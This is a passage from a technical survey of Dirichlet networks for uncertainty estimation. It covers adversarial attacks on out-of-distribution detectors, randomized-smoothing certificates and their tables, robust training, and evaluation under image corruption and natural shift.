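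A rate of 25% is still a poor operating point. At the threshold that defines it, the detector rejects a quarter of clean images and lets a quarter of the attacks through. An operator who can reject only 5% of clean images has to accept more successful attacks. The 50% that Malinin and Gales call the maximum is a limit only for attacks that copy the uncertainty of the clean image. Their ten-step attacks of 2018 exceeded 90% against the weaker networks, because those networks were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, they suggest rejecting images with unusually low as well as unusually high uncertainty.

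### Attacks left out of the training

This method is also outlier exposure, but with perturbed images instead of photographs from another data set. As in earlier sections, the test is therefore how well the network handles kinds of attack it did not train on.

The 15% peak shows that training on FGSM also protects the network against BIM and MIM, which were not used in training. But the three attacks are similar, since they all follow the gradient of a similar loss and limit the largest change to any pixel value. Malinin and Gales also tested a less similar version of the attacks, which limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, and these were marginally more successful. They did not test two stronger methods, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an elastic-net attack, because adapting these to prior networks was difficult.

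They also transferred attacks between networks that differed only in their random initial weights. In 2019, these attacks failed entirely against the prior networks. This is reassuring about attackers who can't see the weights, but in 2018 such attacks worked poorly against every network, including the undefended ones, so using a prior network explains only part of the result.

The largest gap is that neither paper tests attacks meant to make a house number look like a familiar object, which matter most for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Every attack in both papers is meant to change the class of a familiar image. The training images included no house numbers, perturbed or otherwise, and the loss does not constrain the network's output near them.

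A Dirichlet network can also be trained without outliers. *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Tsiligkaridis, 2019) changes the loss of evidential deep learning to limit the largest error in the class probabilities and penalise evidence for wrong classes. Tsiligkaridis reports that the resulting network detects adversarial examples much better than earlier methods. Because the loss has no term for perturbed inputs, any such advantage comes from how the network extrapolates, and it needs testing against adaptive attacks before anyone relies on it.

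### Training for a steady answer

Kopetzki and colleagues added perturbed copies of the images to the training data, made with label attacks for some networks, uncertainty attacks for others, and random noise for the rest.

Training on label attacks made the predicted classes more robust to such attacks. It did not help any of the four Dirichlet networks detect them, as expected if the perturbed copies count as familiar data. Malinin and Gales train for a wide Dirichlet on a perturbed image, whereas Kopetzki and colleagues train for a steady output, so a designer has to choose between them. The choice also determines how the network scores on a certificate, because a network trained to flag slightly perturbed images cannot keep its output constant around a clean one.

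### How noisy votes give a guarantee

A certificate guarantees that the answer will not change if the input moves less than a given distance in any direction. Kopetzki and colleagues obtained certificates with randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) established for ordinary classifiers. That paper reports an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% for perturbations of Euclidean length below 0.5.

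The method requires a binary label, so the tester sets a threshold on an uncertainty score. Inputs with differential entropy below the threshold are labeled ID, and all others OOD. The tester then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input and uses the network to label every copy. The smoothed detector returns the majority label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the majority label. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some of the votes may change. The worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. For that arrangement, the probability drops from p to

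Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The majority label survives as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.1, a 60% majority gives a radius of 0.025, a 90% majority gives 0.13 and a 99% majority gives 0.23.

The tester estimates p from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds with high probability. Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If 100,000 copies agree and the tester wants 99.9% confidence, the lower limit for p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. The largest radii that Kopetzki and colleagues report are 0.38, 0.76 and 1.91 for σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which equal this maximum after rounding.

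The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes the radius as the distance within which this is sure to hold. If the prediction is wrong, it is therefore guaranteed to stay wrong within that radius. Kopetzki and colleagues call such inputs certified wrong and consider them worse than adversarial examples.

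### Certificates for CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Kopetzki and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images as ID and SVHN house numbers as OOD, using differential entropy as the score. The table gives results from the 2020 version of their study, at σ = 0.1, for networks without robust training. The percentages are shares of all inputs in each group.

| Network | ID certified correct | Mean radius | ID certified wrong | OOD certified correct | Mean radius |
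|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 83.2 | 0.26 | 15.9 | 3.7 | 0.10 |
| PostNet | 23.6 | 0.17 | 74.9 | 99.3 | 0.23 |
| Distilled network | 63.7 | 0.24 | 35.1 | 27.9 | 0.17 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 | 0.15 | 43.0 | 54.9 | 0.11 |

Kopetzki and colleagues report wrong certificates without separating ID from OOD images. The numbers fit only the ID images, because in every row they and the correct ID certificates add up to between 96% and 99%, and the remainder are images without a clear majority. The results therefore omit the more dangerous mistake of certifying a house number as familiar. This mistake must be very common for the prior network. If undecided votes were as rare for house numbers as for CIFAR-10 images, the network certified more than 90% of the house numbers as familiar.

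A detector that gives every input the same answer would get 100% in one group and 0% in the other, an average of 50%. The prior network averages 43% and the distilled network 46%, both below that baseline. The evidential network averages 54% and PostNet 61%.

Much of this probably reflects how the networks respond to noise, because the vote uses noisy images and these networks had trained on clean ones. At σ = 0.1, the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 26 brightness levels, which is clearly visible. At σ = 0.5, PostNet labelled all the CIFAR-10 images and all the house numbers as OOD, while the prior network labelled all of them as ID. Both results fit the networks' designs, since PostNet's density gives little evidence to codes far from the training data, and a prior network with CIFAR-100 as its outliers has learned nothing about heavy noise. Calling a very noisy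 image unfamiliar is defensible, but the certificate counts it as a mistake when the underlying image is from CIFAR-10.

### What robust training did to the certificates

The next table shows the effect of each kind of training at σ = 0.1. Each cell gives the share of ID images with a correct certificate, followed by the same share for OOD images.

| Network | No robust training | Label attacks | Uncertainty attacks | Random noise |
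|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 83.2 / 3.7 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 99.2 | 1.5 / 97.5 |
| PostNet | 23.6 / 99.3 | 22.2 / 99.4 | 30.3 / 94.9 | 63.3 / 93.4 |
| Distilled network | 63.7 / 27.9 | 49.0 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 81.5 | 68.6 / 86.3 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 / 54.9 | 29.4 / 96.6 | 38.6 / 77.9 | 58.9 / 92.9 |

Training on attacks mostly increased certificates for one group of images while reducing them for the other. When trained on label attacks, the evidential network's certified share rose 42 points on house numbers and fell 24 points on CIFAR-10 images. When the distilled network was trained on uncertainty attacks, the share of in-distribution images certified wrong rose from 35.1% to 61.2%.

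Training on noise worked better. It improved both shares for the distilled and the evidential network, and it raised PostNet's share by 40 points on ID images while lowering it by six on house numbers. The average of the two shares rose by 17 points for PostNet, 22 for the evidential network and 32 for the distilled one. Across all four networks and all three noise levels, training on noise raised this average in 11 of 12 cases. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that no kind of training consistently reduces wrong certificates. That is correct for their table of wrong certificates, which omits the house numbers, but it understates the benefit of noise. The benefit again comes from exposure, since these networks trained on the kind of noisy image on which the vote takes place. It is little evidence of how the unsmoothed network would perform under an attack.

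The prior network gained the least, and its results went from one extreme to the other as the noise level changed. After training on label attacks, it certified 99.8% of ID images and no house numbers at σ = 0.1, but no ID images and every house number at σ = 0.2. The mean radii were 0.38 and 0.76, the maximum possible at those noise levels, so practically every vote was unanimous. At each noise level, the network gave nearly every image the same answer, which made it robust but useless for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

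### Whether the trade-off is real

Kopetzki and colleagues read these results as a trade-off in which each network is robust either on ID data or on OOD data. But ID and OOD images are far enough apart for the smoothed detector to certify both. The detector cannot guarantee ID within a radius R₁ of one image and OOD within R₂ of another if the two regions overlap, so R₁ + R₂ can't exceed the distance between the images. Two CIFAR-sized images whose values typically differ by a tenth of the brightness range are 5.5 apart, and the largest possible radii at σ = 0.1 add up to 0.76.

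The threshold is a more likely cause. Suppose a network's precision is 100 on clean ID images and 20 on clean house numbers, and the threshold is 50. If noise lowers these values to 40 and 10, the detector labels everything OOD, although a threshold of 25 would still separate the two groups perfectly. Kopetzki and colleagues chose a threshold for each network that maximised the share of correct ID and OOD labels on validation data. They acknowledge that this choice determines which group does well. It also requires OOD examples, which an operator may not have.

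The prior network's AUROC on clean images was only 62.4%, so no threshold would have given it good results in both groups. The other three networks, including PostNet, had AUROCs of 87% to 88%, so a better threshold might have helped them considerably.

A tester could find out by choosing the threshold on noisy validation images, or by repeating the certification at a range of thresholds and plotting the two shares of correct certificates against each other. The plot would be a certified version of the ROC curve. Each network needs only one set of noisy copies, because the tester can store the scores and apply every threshold to them.

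### Smoothing the score

In the 2021 conference version, Kopetzki and colleagues describe adversarial training's effect as minor and report that median smoothing significantly increases the robustness of Dirichlet networks. The certificates above should therefore not be read as their final conclusion about smoothing. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) mentions that others had already used the median to certify regression models.

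Median smoothing replaces the vote with the median score of the noisy copies, so it needs no threshold. By the same flat-boundary argument, if an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the new median must lie between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) percentiles of the old scores. For d = σ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the 16th percentile of precision for a CIFAR-10 image is 60, and the 84th percentile for a house number is 40. Then no perturbation of length σ to one or both images can reverse their order. The share of all CIFAR-10 and house-number pairs with a guaranteed order is a lower bound on the AUROC under attack, apart from the error in estimating the percentiles. The median also suits precision better than the mean, because a few noisy copies with evidence in the millions would dominate a mean.

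*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adds an "uncertain" answer to a smoothed classifier, so an attack succeeds only if it produces a confident wrong class. This enlarges the radius within which the guarantee holds. In a small test with a CIFAR-10 classifier and 200 OOD images, the "uncertain" answer was more common on OOD than on ID images. The classifier was not a Dirichlet network and used the margin as its uncertainty score, but the same construction could use a Dirichlet network's precision.

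Both forms of smoothing remove the main practical attraction of a Dirichlet network, its single forward pass. The guarantee applies only to the vote or the median, so an operator has to compute one of these for every input. At the speed Charpentier and colleagues measured for PostNet, 100,000 noisy copies take about two seconds per image. Using fewer copies takes less computation but certifies a smaller radius. At σ = 0.1, a unanimous vote of 100 copies gives a radius of 0.15, compared with 0.38 for 100,000, and still takes 20 times as much computation as an ensemble of five.

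## Testing under corruption and other natural shifts

Attacks and certificates describe the worst change within a given distance. Natural shifts arise without anyone optimising them, as when fog settles on a road, a sensor wears out, or a camera photographs an animal that was missing from the training data. A Dirichlet network's uncertainty estimates help under these shifts only if they are high when its predictions are wrong, and telling house numbers from photographs of animals does not prove that they are.

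### What a warning should do in each kind of shift

| Shift | Example | Correct answer | What the uncertainty score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A blurred picture of a cat | Still "cat" | Rise with the error rate |
| Changed measuring conditions | A new camera, a warmer motor, a drive at night | Usually unchanged | Rise with the error rate |
| New classes far from the old ones | A house number shown to an animal classifier | None of the classes | Exceed the score of almost every familiar input |
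| New classes close to the old ones | A fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs | None of the classes | Exceed the score of almost every familiar input |

A classifier that recognises a cat through light fog should stay certain, so NatPN's insensitivity to features its task doesn't need is harmless in such a case.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes a similar distinction between a car trained on daylight videos that has to drive at night and a car that encounters an unknown kind of object. It also calls OOD detection only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because whether an input is OOD does not depend on the model. Two networks with error rates of 5% and 60% on the same foggy pictures are scored against the same OOD labels, although they should report different levels of uncertainty.

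Test sets often cover only the easier kinds of new class. To get a clean semantic shift for a CIFAR-10 classifier, Ray used 50 CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as flowers and household items, and left out related classes such as bears and foxes.

### The corruption tests of PostNet and NatPN

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images in 2019. It includes 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. The original labels remain valid, so a tester can measure the error rate at every severity without relabelling the images.

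In the PostNet and NatPN papers, Charpentier and colleagues used these images to check whether precision falls as the pictures get worse. Their measure is

ratio(s) = mean precision at severity s / mean precision at the baseline.

The PostNet paper uses severity 1 as the reference point, and the NatPN paper uses the clean images. In both papers, the ratio fell faster for the new network than for the competing models as severity rose, while the new network's accuracy stayed competitive. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that their networks become less certain on worse images, as desired. The PostNet paper reports that competing models kept the same confidence while making more mistakes.

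The two sets of curves are not comparable because the PostNet paper divides by mean precision at severity 1, while the NatPN paper divides by mean precision on clean images. If mean precision is 1,000 on clean images, 400 at severity 1 and 200 at severity 5, the PostNet paper's ratio at severity 5 is 50% and the NatPN paper's is 20%. The PostNet paper's ratio also leaves out any fall in precision between clean images and severity 1.

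Another weakness of the PostNet comparison was its small convolutional encoder, with which PostNet classified 76.5% of the clean images correctly, the reverse-KL prior network 62.9%, and the forward-KL one 48.8%. A network that gets half the clean images wrong should start with low precision and has less accuracy to lose, so a flatter curve isn't necessarily a fault.

### Why a falling ratio does not show calibration

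A score is calibrated if it corresponds to a known rate of error. The ratio of precision on corrupted images to precision on clean ones is calculated without using the network's errors, so it cannot test calibration. It can fall steeply while the network remains far too confident. Suppose corrupting an image reduces a ten-class PostNet's evidence from 10,000 to 1,000, all for one class. The precision drops from 10,010 to 1,010, a ratio of about 10%. But the network's predicted probability of error, which is 9/(10 + n) for evidence n on one class, rises only from 0.09% to 0.9%.

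If the precision of a prior network with a target evidence of 100 falls from 110 to 33, the ratio is 30%, and its predicted probability of error rises from 8% to 27%. If the true error rate on the corrupted images is 30%, this network gives a much better warning than the network with the steeper curve, even though its precision falls proportionally less. Its ratio also cannot go below 10/110, or 9%, unless concentration parameters fall below 1, because a flat Dirichlet still has a precision of 10.

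The mean is also sensitive to a few extreme values, which a density easily produces. If 99 images have a precision of 1,000 and one has 100,000, the mean is 1,990. If corruption lowers only the extreme value to 1,000, the mean nearly halves, while the median stays at 1,000.

Finally, the ratio does not show which images lose precision. Corruption might lower precision equally for images the network still gets right and those it now gets wrong, in which case the score would not help in deciding which answers to trust.

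### Comparing error rates at equal precision

A better check sets precision bands using clean validation images, measures the error rate in each band, then measures it again on shifted images in the same bands. If precision means the same thing under shift, each band's error rate stays the same, and the shift only moves images from higher bands to lower ones.

In the invented example below, two networks have identical results on 1,000 clean images. The same corruption then moves the same number of images into each band for both networks.

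| Precision | Clean images | Error rate, both networks | Corrupted images | Error rate, network A | Error rate, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 800 | 2% | 300 | 2% | 24% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 150 | 20% | 300 | 20% | 30% |
| Below 100 | 50 | 60% | 400 | 60% | 36% |
| All | 1,000 | 7.6% | 1,000 | 30.6% | 30.6% |

If the average precision within each band is 2,000, 400 and 50, the overall mean for both networks falls from 1,663 to 740, which is 45% of its original value. Both networks also have the same accuracy. But an operator who accepts only answers with a precision above 1,000 still gets an error rate of 2% from network A, compared with 24% from network B.

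The AUROC for detecting wrong answers shows part of the difference. If images in the same band count as ties, it is 82% for network A and 56% for network B on the corrupted images. AUROC alone is not enough, because if a shift multiplied every precision by ten, the AUROC on the shifted images would not change, but many more wrong answers would pass a fixed threshold.

Each band needs enough images to separate real errors from chance. In the top band, 2% of 300 images is 6 errors, and chance rarely raises that above 11, so network B's 72 errors are too many to put down to chance. A band of 20 images would provide little evidence. The tester should also repeat the check with the highest class probability as the score, because the best precision, by the formula derived earlier, does not depend on class overlap. An image too blurred to tell a cat from a dog may therefore correctly get high precision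 even though the predicted class is no better than a guess between the two. The check is uninformative for new classes, where the error rate is 100% in every band, so the detection tests from the earlier sections apply instead.

### Density-based scores against ordinary ones

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021; ICML 2022) tested whether single-pass uncertainty scores rank errors correctly under shift. It compared six single-pass methods with dropout sampling, an ensemble and the entropy of an ordinary classifier.

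Four of the six methods use a density in the latent space. DDU, MIR and DCU fit a mixture of Gaussians to the features after training, while PostNet learns its flows jointly with the encoder. To resist feature collapse, DDU limits how much each layer can stretch distances, MIR makes the features reconstruct the input, and DCU pretrains the network to tell individual images apart. Of the other two methods, DUQ measures the distance to a learned centre for each class, and SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and takes its score from the predictions. Postels and colleagues cite NatPN but tested neither it nor any prior network.

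The classification experiments used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested on the corrupted images. The segmentation experiments, where the network assigns a class to each pixel, used two sets of street scenes. Cityscapes-C applies the same synthetic corruptions to real photographs. CARLA-C comes from a driving simulator and either lowers the sun from its midday height to just below the horizon or adds rain in four steps. The table gives AUROC in percent for separating wrong from correct predictions, pooled over all severities including clean data.

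| Method | Source of the score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Entropy of the prediction | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Dropout sampling | Disagreement between passes | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | Prediction | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DUQ | Distance to class centre | 77.3 | – | – | – |
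| DCU | Latent density | 79.4 | 75.0 | – | – |
| MIR | Latent density | 79.0 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| PostNet | Latent density | 78.4 | 74.3 | – | – |
| DDU | Latent density | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

PostNet was level with the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10-C and two points behind it on CIFAR-100-C. Postels and colleagues put it among the poorly calibrated methods, which is fair compared with the ensemble but a little harsh compared with the ordinary classifier. Their second measure, rAULC, is higher when the most certain predictions are more accurate. Ordering predictions at random scores 0, and a perfect ordering scores 1. On CIFAR-100-C, PostNet scored 0.603 and the ordinary classifier 0.596, so PostNet's density made little difference. In the probly benchmark on ImageNet, PostNet was worse than an ordinary network at rejecting its own errors.

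PostNet needed ten latent dimensions or fewer, and its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images was 52.0%, compared with 61.0% for the ordinary classifier. Postels and colleagues left it out of the segmentation tests because joint training of the flows was unstable.

Density-based methods had their worst results on CARLA-C, the most realistic test. DDU scored below 50%, so it was slightly more certain about wrong pixels than about correct ones. No method clearly beat the ordinary classifier there. SNGP scored marginally lower than it on both measures, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperforms it. The averages don't show one weakness of the ordinary classifier. With the sun below the horizon, the networks in the paper's examples labelled most of the sky as building, and the ordinary one was the most confident in that label.

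Their explanation is that an input's position in feature space gives some information about whether the prediction is correct, but a density doesn't take the prediction into account and so misses ambiguity. This agrees with the point about blurred cats and dogs, and with SNGP's better results. For PostNet they used the largest concentration parameter as the score, which is lower than the precision when evidence is split between classes, and this may have partly reduced the problem.

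In the same study, DCU detected OOD inputs better than the ensemble but was almost six points worse at ranking errors on corrupted images. With clean CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, DCU reached an AUROC of 99.2% against SVHN and 92.1% against CIFAR-100, compared with 93.7% and 75.8% for the ensemble. Postels and colleagues also counted STL-10 as OOD for CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. A network that correctly and confidently classifies an STL-10 aeroplane therefore scores worse on this test.

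Constraining the encoder, a possible remedy for feature collapse discussed in the section on densities, did not reliably help either. Postels and colleagues tested different constraint strengths on rotated MNIST digits, and only MIR ranked errors better as the constraint got stronger. For DUQ, the best penalty weight found was zero, which means no constraint.

### Corrupted images as outliers

Shen and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, also used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but as a fourth outlier set. In the comparison described earlier, the AUROC for separating corrupted from clean images ranged from 69.7% for NatPN to 98.8% for evidential deep learning.

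These scores are a poor measure of calibration because the corruptions have very different effects. Shuffling the pixels destroys the picture, so every network should be uncertain. A change of contrast may leave a ship perfectly recognisable, yet a network that stays certain and correct gets a lower score.

### Seasons, cities and sensors

In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues tested a natural shift between seasons. They trained networks to predict hourly bicycle rentals in summer, then tested whether the epistemic score separated summer from the other seasons. The table gives AUC-PR in percent. If they compared 15% of the summer data with another whole season, as their split for the motor data suggests, a random score would get about 13%.

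| Network | Target distribution | Winter | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatPN | Normal | 55.0 | 23.3 | 27.8 |
| Ensemble | Normal | 42.5 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| NatPN | Poisson | 85.2 | 37.0 | 42.7 |
| Ensemble | Poisson | 83.9 | 34.2 | 41.3 |

The warnings were clearest for winter, as they should be, since it differs most from summer. NatPN had a small lead over the ensemble in most cases. But the paper reports one prediction error per network, not one per season, so it doesn't show whether the warnings were in proportion to the mistakes. Stronger warnings also didn't come with better calibration across the two target distributions. The Poisson version of NatPN gave much stronger warnings than the normal version, but its calibration error was 31.0, against 2.0.

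Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns other kinds of model and bears on Dirichlet networks by analogy. Using clean validation data to translate precision into an error rate is post-hoc calibration, and several groups have studied how well such calibration holds up as the data shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that post-hoc calibration improved image classifiers at corruption severities 1 and 2, helped much less beyond that, and under severe shift could leave them worse than with no calibration. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) likewise found that calibration helped models that predict properties of drug molecules less as the test data drifted further from the calibration data.

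Neither higher accuracy nor ensembling guarantees reliable uncertainty estimates under these shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared encoders for satellite images. On clean images, the more accurate encoders also ranked their errors better, with a rank correlation of about 0.73, but under cloud and sensor noise the correlation fell sharply, reaching −0.53 in some cases. For street scenes with blur, fog and other corruptions, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) concludes that ensembling alone does not reliably correct calibration.

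In the best recent result for densities, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) adds a density to the step that calibrates a 3D object detector for driving. Under corruption, ordinary post-hoc calibration did little better than no calibration, while the density-aware versions consistently did better than the ordinary ones. They also improved the calibration of the predicted classes when a detector trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston was tested on scenes from Singapore. The density corrects a prediction instead of replacing it, which fits the diagnosis of Postels and colleagues. Someone building a PostNet or NatPN could try the same by fitting the error rate as a function of both precision and the highest class probability.

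### Outliers or a density?

The evidence does not settle which kind of Dirichlet network copes better with natural shift. The falling ratios in the PostNet and NatPN papers favour density-based networks, but they ignore errors. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, PostNet detected corruption better than the prior network and NatPN detected it less well, but at least one of the three networks had probably trained badly. Postels and colleagues ranked errors but included no network trained with outliers. A fair test would use the same encoder for both kinds of network and report error rates at equal precision.

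A prior network trained with CIFAR-100 as its outliers learns to tell two sets of clean photographs apart. Heavily blurred ships are rare in both sets, so the loss does not determine the precision the network assigns them. Adding corrupted images as outliers would determine it, but with a flat target the network would also reject lightly corrupted images that it classifies correctly.

A graded target avoids this. With ten classes, target evidence of 80, 20 and 5 for the correct class corresponds to predicted error rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, respectively. The designer could measure the error rate on validation images at each severity and choose the target to match, then measure again after training, because training on corrupted images usually lowers the error rate. The usual target of 100 for clean images corresponds to 8%, close to the error rates that Malinin and Gales reported for CIFAR-10.

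Such a network would have seen the corruptions it is tested on, so here too the test needs whole families of corruptions withheld from training. Four of the 15 corruptions are kinds of blur and three are kinds of noise. Withholding only motion blur would leave the other three kinds of blur in training, so the designer should withhold all four.
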